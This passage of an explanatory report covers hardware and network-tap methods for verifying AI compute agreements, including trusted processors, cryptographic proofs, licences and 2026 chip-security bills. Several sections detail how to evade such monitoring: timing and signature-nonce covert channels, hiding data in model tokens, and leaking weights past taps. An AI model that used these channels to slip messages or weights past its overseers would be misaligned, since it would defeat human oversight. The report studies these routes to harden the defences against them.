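Petrie and colleagues apply the same idea to safety tests. A developer may not want to hand over its model, and a tester may not want to reveal the questions in case the developer trains the model to pass. Both could encrypt their material for a trusted processor, which would run the test and release only the result. However, the developer could not inspect the test, so a dishonest tester could make the result depend on one bit of the model's weights. Each run would leak at most one bit, so limiting the number of runs would keep the loss small.

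For more complicated rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could read the logs inside the data centre and report only its verdict. The model could run on separate secure hardware or on the monitored accelerators. If it ran on the accelerators, the trusted processor would have to recheck part of the model's work too.

### Hidden messages

Petrie and colleagues promise owners that the trusted processor will never "phone home" without their permission and review. An owner can read a plain statement before sending it on, but a malicious device could still hide information in how it sends the statement. It could delay a message by a few milliseconds to signal a 1 and send it promptly to signal a 0. It could also put data in unused fields or in the padding that brings a message up to a standard length.

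Owners can close these routes fairly easily. A buffer the owner controls can hold each message and release it at a fixed time. A strict format can leave no free fields and allow only one way to write each claim. The owner knows its own model's hash, the limit, the firmware version and the verifier's number, so it can write out the expected message and compare it with the one the chip sends.

It cannot do the same for the signature, because only the device has the private key. Many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so one message can have very many valid signatures. A malicious device could choose the random number so that part of the signature encodes a secret. The signature would still be valid and would look random to the owner. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described such hidden channels in 1983. One byte per certificate would be far too slow for stealing model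 weights, but 32 certificates could carry a 256-bit encryption key.

Designers can avoid this with a scheme that permits only one valid signature for each message and key, as one common form of RSA does. But RSA is vulnerable to quantum computers, and the quantum-resistant signature standards that NIST published in 2024 allow many valid signatures for the same message. The owner cannot choose the random number alone, because in common schemes anyone who knows it can work out the private key. In some protocols, the owner and the device both contribute to the number, and the owner can check that the device used the owner's share. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets already use such a protocol.

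An air gap gives the owner more control. In his talk on flexHEG, Dalrymple said the core functions should work on a machine with no outside connection, or with a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that rule updates could enter without anything leaving. Certificates must still come out for verification, but a person could carry them out after the owner reviewed them.

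Cankaya warns that owners could also hide messages in a model's ordinary answers, which would pass through even a fully monitored network. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest how much data could be hidden this way. If an owner could choose freely between two tokens at one position in 50 without exceeding the normal mismatch rate, a service that produced a billion tokens a day could send out about 2.5 megabytes of hidden data each day. That would be plenty for keys or instructions, but sending the weights of the largest Llama 3 model would take almost 900 years.

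### Looking for backdoors

An owner can review only what a device sends through its official output. A backdoor in the trusted processor could also falsify counts or leave its keys easy to steal. Petrie and Aarne recommend comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

The chance that a random inspection includes an altered chip depends on what share of the chips the manufacturer has altered. Fifty scans would have a 99.5% chance of including one if one chip in ten were altered, but only a 0.5% chance if one in 10,000 were. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

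An FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, would make sabotage harder. Its regular structure is easier to compare with the design, and its maker cannot know which part of the chip will handle the keys. Users could also load several versions of the same circuit, each arranged differently.

Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept a result only if at least two agree. If each manufacturer independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, there would be a 2.8% chance that two or more were. Industrial processors already run identical cores in step to catch random faults, but that does not protect against a backdoor in the shared design, so the proposal needs processors from different manufacturers.

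The same arrangement could expose hidden messages in signatures. If all three processors held the same private key and followed a fixed rule for choosing the random number, their signatures would have to match exactly. But a thief could then get the key by breaking the weakest of the three. Comparing outputs would also not stop one processor from leaking secrets by radio.

The evidence that software can be secured is stronger than the evidence for hardware. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that mathematical proof can rule out exploitable bugs in software. Such proofs cover only the properties engineers specify, and they assume that the hardware behaves as described. Dalrymple is less sure that hardware can withstand physical and electromagnetic attacks.

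### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof would remove much of this dependence on hardware. The party that did a calculation produces a short proof that it did so correctly, without revealing its private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, and that most of the computation goes into producing it. The proof covers only the calculation as its designers encoded it, so the encoding has to specify the model and the input. The proof also doesn't cover other work on the same chips, so a verifier would still have to account for idle capacity.

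Researchers have produced such proofs for language models of useful size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives timings for zkLLM, an earlier system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards proofs of training and reports the resources needed to prove one pass through a model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the prover commits to a whole calculation and then proves randomly chosen pieces of it.

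| System | Parameters in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One complete inference | 6.5 minutes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | One pass over 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | Five of the 163 pieces of one inference | 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of preparation |

At 400 trillion operations per second, an H100 could run the 512-token pass in about 0.03 seconds. If the prover used a similar chip, the proof took about 4,000 times as long as the calculation. Proving every such pass for a trillion training tokens, one after another, would take about 8,000 years, excluding the gradient calculations. IFP, a think tank that wants a public research programme on hardware verification, calls software-only proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI.

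Proving only a sample of the pieces takes less work but gives less assurance. Proving five pieces out of 163 gives a 3% chance of catching a single false piece, so an owner would have to cheat often before detection became likely. The proof in *Seal, Then Sample* applies to a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and a GPU that runs the same model in floating point may give a different answer.

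Random recomputation by a trusted processor would need far less computing power, about half a percent of the accelerator's, but the hardware for it is less developed. IFP estimates that a mature prototype would take three years and around $30 million. The proofs that Ganji wants accelerators to give their trusted processors could each be a single message, which would reduce their overhead.

Proofs may be more practical for the last step, which reduces a detailed record to a simple claim. Adding up the entries in a FLOP log for a million accelerators takes only a million additions, far less computation than training a model. A proof of that sum could show that the total is below the limit without revealing the log. The verifier would not have to trust the processor that added the entries, but it would still have to trust the processors that counted the operations.

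## Verifying with network taps instead of a trusted chip

Rival states could rely on the same trusted processor only if each believed it had no hidden flaws. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI-safety organisation, doubts that either could ever be sure. His 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, advises researchers to put much less effort into complex chips that both sides must trust. He proposes instead to copy the traffic on a data centre's cables and have each side check it with its own computers.

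### The case against a shared chip

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for three decades. An inspector can identify a nuclear warhead by its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. Both sides therefore have to trust an electronic device that reads the measurements and shows only a yes or a no. According to Cankaya's draft, nobody has achieved that trust with anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. He also cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

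His other evidence comes from hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. In 2013, researchers showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a random-number generator without altering its wiring or layout, by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. One reader of the draft suggested testing the chip's random numbers, but the sabotaged generator's output passed NIST's standard tests.

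In 2014, one group distinguished a chip's dopants with an electron microscope, so Cankaya goes too far in calling such changes nearly impossible to detect even with that tool. However, the group had to strip the chip down almost to its transistors, which destroys it. Inspectors could therefore examine only a sample and would have to assume that the other chips were the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after installation, either.

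The objection is strongest between rival states. A regulator overseeing domestic companies may accept a chip from a manufacturer it already trusts.

### From copied traffic to an audit

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts its own computers, and both sides need to trust only simple optical parts that they can inspect. The accelerators sit in a guarded building and can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The system would work as follows:

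1. A passive optical splitter copies the traffic on each cable. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Inspectors can check it with a microscope.
2. The verifier's network tap hashes the copied data in fixed groups of packets. It does not interpret the contents, so it can be a simple circuit with no software to attack.
3. The hashes leave through another splitter, which gives the owner the same signal that the verifier receives. The owner recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
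4. The owner keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed evaluation environment inside its own data centre, with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
6. At least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and test it against the rules. The owner trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last, and they share as little hardware and software as possible.
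7. If their verdicts agree, both sides receive the result, which can be as short as a list of the hashes tested.

A hash commits the owner to the data without revealing it. An owner that deleted or altered the record of a forbidden job could not produce data matching the hash, so it would fail the audit. Random sampling keeps the work manageable, since 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false record if one in 1,000 is false.

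The evaluation environment needs fast accelerators to repeat the calculations, which brings back the problem of complex chips. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer send the inputs to an untrusted accelerator and compare its answer with the owner's claim. The accelerator never receives the claim, so it cannot copy it. But the owner also supplies the inputs and might be able to hide the expected answer in them.

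If the verdicts disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the parties investigate. A malicious computer could leak information by failing on purpose, because each failure can signal one bit to the verifier. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

Other recent work on international agreements contains parts of this design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and proposes "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. It rates the feasibility as medium and gives a timeline of one to five years. Cankaya's rival sets of computers are meant to remove the need for a jointly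 trusted data centre.

### Getting results out unnoticed

Taps on the outside cables are meant to make secret work useless by preventing the owner from getting the results out unnoticed, though they do not show what the accelerators calculate.

A sender can hide a message in network packets, for example in the arbitrary numbers in their headers or in the gaps between them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device called an active warden overwrites the headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some header fields must stay unpredictable for security, so the warden fills them with random numbers. Each side commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the warden uses the XOR of the two, which neither side can control.

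A model's answers could carry much more hidden data. The same paper estimates that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without approximate recomputation detecting it. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the owner could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it explains why the design depends on recomputation that matches exactly.

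The owner could also send data by routes other than the tapped cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators to be effective. Cankaya considers radio and the power supply the most dangerous of the other routes, and suggests countering them with filters and jamming. He thinks limiting hidden channels to less than about a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

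At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to send out of the building, but a 10-kilobyte document would take 80 seconds. The taps would therefore be much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at preventing its use there, for example to solve a research problem whose answer fits on a few pages.

### Which cables to tap, and at what cost

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of equipment for different parts of a data centre.

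| Cables | What taps could record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside | Hashes of everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack, such as NVLink | Nothing, unless the hardware's makers cooperate | No estimate |

Outside traffic is cheap to monitor because there is little of it. Cankaya calculates that 256 Hopper GPUs serving a large model would produce 385,000 tokens per second. At about 250 bytes per token, most of it overhead, they would send 0.77 gigabits per second. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if traffic were 100 times greater, the tapping equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

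These figures leave out the guards, the evaluation environment and the stored data. At 600 gigabits per second, the owner would accumulate about 6.5 petabytes a day, although the repetitive packaging should compress well.

The optical links between accelerators carry far too much data to record in full. A group of 256 GPUs may have 205 terabits per second of capacity for exchanging data with other groups. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the capacity would require about $25,000 of equipment for a group that costs $12 million. The owner could not predict which data the verifier would sample, and even a small block of gradients is distinctive enough to identify the calculation that produced it.

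Copper cables carry electrical signals, which a passive splitter cannot copy. A tap would have to receive and interpret the signal, either inside the switch or in a device that boosts it along the cable. Cankaya expects this to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls taps on NVLink or an accelerator's memory very difficult, and taps between servers somewhat less difficult. Taps therefore miss the traffic inside a rack, as a monitored network card does. They miss even more with Google's TPUs, which can form groups of more than 9,000 chips. A whole frontier training run could finish inside one such group without its gradients crossing a tap between groups.

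Memory tests might cover part of this gap. The verifier would fill the accelerators' memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it. Quick, correct answers would show that no space remained for a hidden model. An owner that kept the random data on another server would respond more slowly, because reading memory over the network takes one to two microseconds, compared with 70 to 200 nanoseconds locally. Filling the memory of a group of accelerators would interrupt their work for tens of minutes. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's across a network.

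### When the traffic is encrypted

A tap on an encrypted link records only ciphertext. A hash of the ciphertext still commits the owner to what it sent, but the evaluation environment cannot repeat the calculation without the key.

The easiest solution is to tap where the data is unencrypted. Traffic from users usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it before it reaches the accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places the tap just behind that gateway. Many internal links are also unencrypted. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct accelerators did not encrypt the links between chips.

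If the owner encrypts internal traffic, it can store the session keys and give them to the evaluation environment after the session ends. An owner who chose the keys freely could hide messages in them, so both sides could contribute to the keys, as they do to the random numbers in headers. The owner should also commit to each key when it starts using it, because AES-GCM does not tie a ciphertext to one key. Cryptographers have shown how to construct a ciphertext that passes the tag check under two different keys and decrypts to different contents under each.

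Disclosing the keys at audit does not work with confidential computing, which hides them from the machine's operator. If the hardware deletes the keys after a session, neither the owner nor the manufacturer can recover them. Cankaya's options are to leave the tapped links unencrypted or to use active taps that decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. Active taps would add complexity and probably some delay.

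Encrypted cluster formation would create the same problem, because the owner never has the session keys. In principle, the trusted processors could wrap an extra copy of each session key for the evaluation environment. But anyone who stole the environment's private key could then read all the traffic they had recorded, and the auditors would again depend on the trusted processors to supply the right keys.

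### What engineers have tested

Network taps are ordinary equipment in other fields. The German stock exchange uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, partly because financial regulations require such records. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable switch that handles 100 gigabits per second. However, each of these devices serves a single operator that trusts it.

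The version for two rivals exists only in software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, a twentieth of the traffic that Cankaya expects from 256 GPUs. The paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Splitters also weaken the original signal. The fibre manufacturer Corning tested tap modules on several kinds of 400-gigabit link and found that enough light remained for the links to work, which is encouraging, although Corning was testing its own product. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which the amount of light reaching receivers varied widely. He expects that diverting even a tenth of the light would measurably increase the failure rate across a large network, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training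 run.

Progress on the full system appears slow. *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a tap for inference, reports that the hardware firm Amodo Design assessed the 17 engineering tasks the approach needs and rated most of them as not started or not on track.

### Objections to the draft

Readers of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a verifier learns nothing from taps about data centres it does not know exist. Cankaya accepted this and left the problem out of his design because he considered it mainly political. FlexHEG's designers also rely on a register of chips, but their design has some advantage because chips with built-in enforcement would keep enforcing the rules in a secret data centre until someone tampered with them.

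Another reader thought exact recomputation would be prohibitively expensive, because every part of the software would have to give reproducible results and any update could break this. Owners would then have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya pointed to his own tests of inference, described earlier, and to DeepSeek's V4, which gives identical results even when the batch size changes. The reader accepted this evidence for inference but not for training.

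Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. His design is therefore least developed for caps on training computation, which the FLOP log was meant to check. He considers such totals too coarse anyway, and wants to verify things such as whether an owner runs only approved models and does not use them for forbidden purposes.

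Rules about purpose make false alarms more likely. Software can check with certainty whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would give much of this work to AI inspectors. If they screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would raise 1,000 false alarms daily. Readers warned that a cheat could hide among these until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya's draft says the parties need to agree on a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but it does not supply one.

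### The case for keeping the trusted processor

FlexHEG's designers had considered this kind of distrust before Cankaya published his draft. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie proposed that rival states develop an open design together and justify every choice in detail, to make it harder to hide a weakness. If the states still distrusted the result, each bloc could make its own trusted processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could trust the device as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude.

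Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The duplication might raise overhead, for example from 5% to 10%, which they hope would be acceptable.

Like Cankaya's, this arrangement compares the outputs of computers from rival suppliers. But flexHEG would have to do this inside every accelerator's enclosure and at the speed of its links, whereas Cankaya's comparison could run slowly in perhaps three well-guarded racks. Locking the device when the outputs differ would also be risky, because a bloc that had hidden a backdoor in its own processor could disable the other bloc's accelerators by making that processor give wrong answers on command.

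An advantage of checking data locally is that nobody has to store it for an audit. With taps, the owner has to keep users' conversations for as long as the agreement requires, even though some AI services delete them immediately to protect their customers.

Owners could also adopt parts of the local approach early. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne argued that data centres should be able to prove to outsiders how they are configured and run, starting with the attestation that their CPUs, GPUs and network chips already support.

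| | Trusted processor | Network taps |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | One chip or a pair of rival chips, and the enclosure | Simple optical parts, guards and inspectors |
| Time to deploy | Several years for new chips, perhaps less for network cards | Weeks or months is the aim, but copper links would take over a year |
| Cost | 5–10% in Aarne and Petrie's example | Under 0.01% for outside links, up to about 2% with internal optical links |
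| Secrecy | The verifier receives a short signed claim | The verifier receives hashes, but the owner must keep the data |
| Traffic covered | Potentially every link, depending on the processor's position | Outside and storage links in full, internal optical links by sample |
| Power to stop a violation | Can block data or disable the accelerator | None |

Network taps can't stop a violation, but this matters less when the violation is slow. Taps collect evidence continuously, so daily audits could expose a forbidden 54-day training run well before it finished. Daily audits would be too late to prevent the theft of a model's weights, which might take minutes over a fast link, but a trusted processor could block the transfer.

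Bandwidth limits could prevent some violations without a trusted processor in every accelerator. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits hindered training while allowing inference. Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of a server tray. As with fixed sets, the limit would have to be very low. Splitters on both sides of the limiter would let each party check that it was working.

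## Enforcement, and who controls keys and updates

A trusted processor on the data path can stop a forbidden job as well as report it. It could withhold session keys, block traffic, limit the accelerator's power or let an operating licence expire. These methods differ in what the owner can still do. Whoever controls the trusted processor could use the same methods to stop lawful work, so the designers have to decide who may change its rules.

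### Ways to stop a job

If the trusted processors don't exchange session keys, the accelerators can't form a cluster, but each can still compute by itself. At 400 trillion operations per second, one H100 would take nearly 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But it could easily run an existing model with 30 billion parameters, which takes up 60 of its 80 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so an owner with 100,000 isolated H100s could run 100,000 copies. Withholding keys therefore works well against large training runs but poorly against misuse of smaller models that already exist. It also doesn't stop a cluster that already has its keys, unless the trusted processors delete them or the keys expire.

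An interlock can stop a running job at once by blocking its traffic. If it blocks everything, the accelerator can finish the instructions it already has, but the results can't leave the chip. The interlock could also block selectively, holding back only the result that would take a model over a cap or rejecting only the kernels it has not approved. The owner's best response to selective blocking is to disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one.

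False alarms are a bigger problem for enforcement than for verification, because the job stops before anyone has investigated. If each trusted processor wrongly blocked a message once every ten years, a training run on 16,000 accelerators would stop more than four times a day. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about eight unexpected interruptions a day from all causes.

Limiting power slows every kind of work. In a simple model of a chip, power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so halving the power leaves about 79% of the speed, and halving the speed requires cutting the power to an eighth. Once a real chip reaches its minimum voltage, further power cuts reduce its speed more sharply. The owner can make up for a moderate limit by using more accelerators or waiting longer. Limiting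 power is therefore most useful as a temporary restriction, for example while inspectors investigate an anomaly.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence makes an accelerator stop unless someone regularly renews its permission to run. The licence would be a short signed message that names the device, gives an expiry date and sets the oldest software version the device may use. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware could add a simple licence check to existing accelerators. If a regulator renewed each licence only after auditors had received evidence of compliance, a system built for verification could also enforce rules without new hardware.

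The minimum version matters because an owner may prefer old software with a known flaw. Some chips already have rollback protection, which compares the version number of new firmware with a number in secure memory and rejects older versions. This stops an owner from going back after an update, but the owner could still choose never to install the update. A licence that requires a minimum version would leave the accelerator idle until the owner installed it.

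The owner can keep using the accelerators as before until the licence expires. With 90-day licences, an owner who started a forbidden 80-day training run just after a renewal could finish it. A 14-day licence would stop the same run less than a fifth of the way through, but it would make owners more dependent on the licensing office. If owners renewed halfway through each term, accelerators would begin to stop after a seven-day outage at that office, compared with 45 days for 90-day licences.

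The device also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back or stop, and Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements. They warn that physical attacks can defeat firmware protections. An owner who bypassed these protections could ignore the expiry date, so full flexHEG enforcement also relies on an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it.

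### Who may change the rules

Petrie and Aarne would let the trusted processor accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones.

The trusted processor usually stores the public keys of *n* parties and a threshold *k*. Each party that approves an update signs a hash of it. The trusted processor checks the signatures and installs the update if at least *k* different parties have signed. It must also check that the update's version number is higher than the current one. Otherwise, an owner could resend an old update with valid signatures and bring back a rule the parties have since replaced.

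Suppose the parties are the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and India, and an update needs signatures from any three of them. Each of the ten possible groups of three can impose a rule on all five. Blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 parties, which is also three here. The United States, the European Union and Japan could therefore impose a rule that China and India had both rejected.

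A thief who copied two of the keys would still need a signature from one more party, but a thief with three keys could send new rules to every device. That thief could also replace the other parties' keys and lock them out, so the parties might require more signatures for key changes, or a waiting period before the changes take effect.

If two parties lose their keys and have no copies, the remaining three must all agree to issue an update, so each gains a veto. If three lose their keys, nobody can change the rules again.

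The table compares several thresholds, assuming that each key has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss over the life of the devices, independently of the other keys.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to block an update | Chance that thieves can impose rules | Chance that lost keys freeze the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
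| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A higher threshold protects better against thieves and against a group of allies, but it makes deadlock more likely. The real risks could be greater if several parties kept their keys in the same product, since one flaw might expose all of those keys.

Aarne and Petrie see consensus among the approvers as a protection against abuse, and they also consider a supermajority. They would make each update expire, so that an owner could not keep old rules indefinitely by declining new ones. If the parties failed to agree on a replacement in time, the device would return to a baseline ruleset. A party that preferred the baseline could get it by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also consider extending the existing rules during a disagreement, but that would favour whoever preferred those rules.

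### The baseline ruleset

The baseline is meant to be both a fallback and a protection for owners, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might guarantee, for example, that an owner can always run small clusters or models that the parties have already judged safe. Even if all the approvers turned against an owner, they could then only reduce its accelerators to the baseline, not switch them off.

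This protection works only if the approvers cannot revoke it. But then they also cannot patch a flaw in the baseline without the owner's consent, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has a reason to refuse. Suppose the baseline guaranteed clusters of 128 H100s with outside links of 1 gigabyte per second. By the earlier estimate, a hundred such clusters could repeat Llama 3's training in nearly five months using methods designed for slow links. A regulator who learned of those methods after deployment could not lower the limit without the owners' consent.

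A programming error in the baseline could be worse, because it might let the owner bypass other rules too. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the baseline short enough to check thoroughly. They could also start with modest guarantees and add a ratchet, a rule that lets the approvers raise the guaranteed cluster size later but never lower it. The owner would have less protection at first, but an early mistake would do less harm.

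### Surveillance, shutdown and sabotage

FlexHEG's designers try to prevent spying by keeping detailed data inside the device, letting the owner review what leaves it and opening the design to inspection. These measures protect against a dishonest manufacturer, but the approvers could still misuse their legitimate powers. In the 3-of-5 example, three parties could sign an update that made the trusted processor disclose more. The owner could read the update and refuse to install it, but might then lose its licence. To prevent this misuse, the baseline would need to limit what any future update can make the processor disclose.

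A licensing system also allows remote shutdown, because an authority can stop an accelerator by refusing to renew its licence. The designers' main safeguards are requiring approval from several parties and guaranteeing a baseline. Automatic rules leave less room for abuse than case-by-case decisions, because owners can find out in advance what would make their accelerators stop.

Rival blocs would find it harder to trust each other's licensing hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since each would want an enclosure that the other could not defeat. They do not think this would work for the trusted processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

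A malicious or faulty update could also stop 100,000 accelerators at once, whereas hardware faults usually affect them one at a time. Installing each update on 1% of the accelerators first would limit the immediate damage to 1,000, but would delay urgent security fixes for the other 99,000.

### The dispute over tracking and kill switches

Nvidia publicly opposes built-in shutdown controls, and in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) it rejected controls that could disable its GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, and its design gave investigators a way to obtain its keys. FlexHEG differs from a secret kill switch because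 owners would know about the mechanism and could inspect it, but a licence requirement could still stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia after the US lifted export restrictions on the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. The episode shows that China objects to controls that a foreign company or government might operate. It is weak evidence of how China would view a system it had helped design and for which it held one of the approval keys.

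US lawmakers have focused on locating chips to prevent smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. It also let the Commerce Department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

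The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could use hardware, firmware, software or physical measures such as periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the text does not require inspections to be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to move smuggled chips.

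Another option is a ping, in which the chip sends a signal that helps establish its location. Some versions measure how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. A stolen key could defeat this test too, because another device near the server could use it to impersonate the chip.

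The industry has given different accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect compulsory tracking to discourage exports, and trade groups warn that Chinese competitors would benefit.

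The bill's supporters say the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also supports location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But the administration has mainly relied on export licences, which control where a company may send chips. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to five countries where it saw a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

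### The bills in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. Its supporters gained momentum in November from a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that US authorities are investigating for alleged chip smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating revised language from several bills to include in the annual defence bill. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

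The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act as requiring manufacturers to track chips, which is stricter than the version the committee passed in March. The final wording was still under negotiation. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

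None of these bills would control what a chip computes. The Chip Security Act would help locate diverted accelerators but would not disable them (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. That requirement would be much closer to the licences in the flexHEG design. A location law could also help flexHEG indirectly, because its designers rely on a register of chips and their locations.

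### How far deployment has come

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, an optional service introduced in December 2025, is the closest thing to compulsory monitoring already in use. When Nvidia introduced it, the company said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. Instead, an open-source program on the host computer sends readings from the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Customers can use the service to monitor their equipment and cryptographically check the GPUs' integrity.

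On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignored it.

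Fleet Intelligence shows that a manufacturer can monitor a large fleet of accelerators without changing the chips. It is much weaker than a trusted processor because it depends partly on software on a computer the owner operates, and it does not control the accelerator's traffic. It also sends its data to the manufacturer, whereas flexHEG would let the owner review each statement before it is sent.

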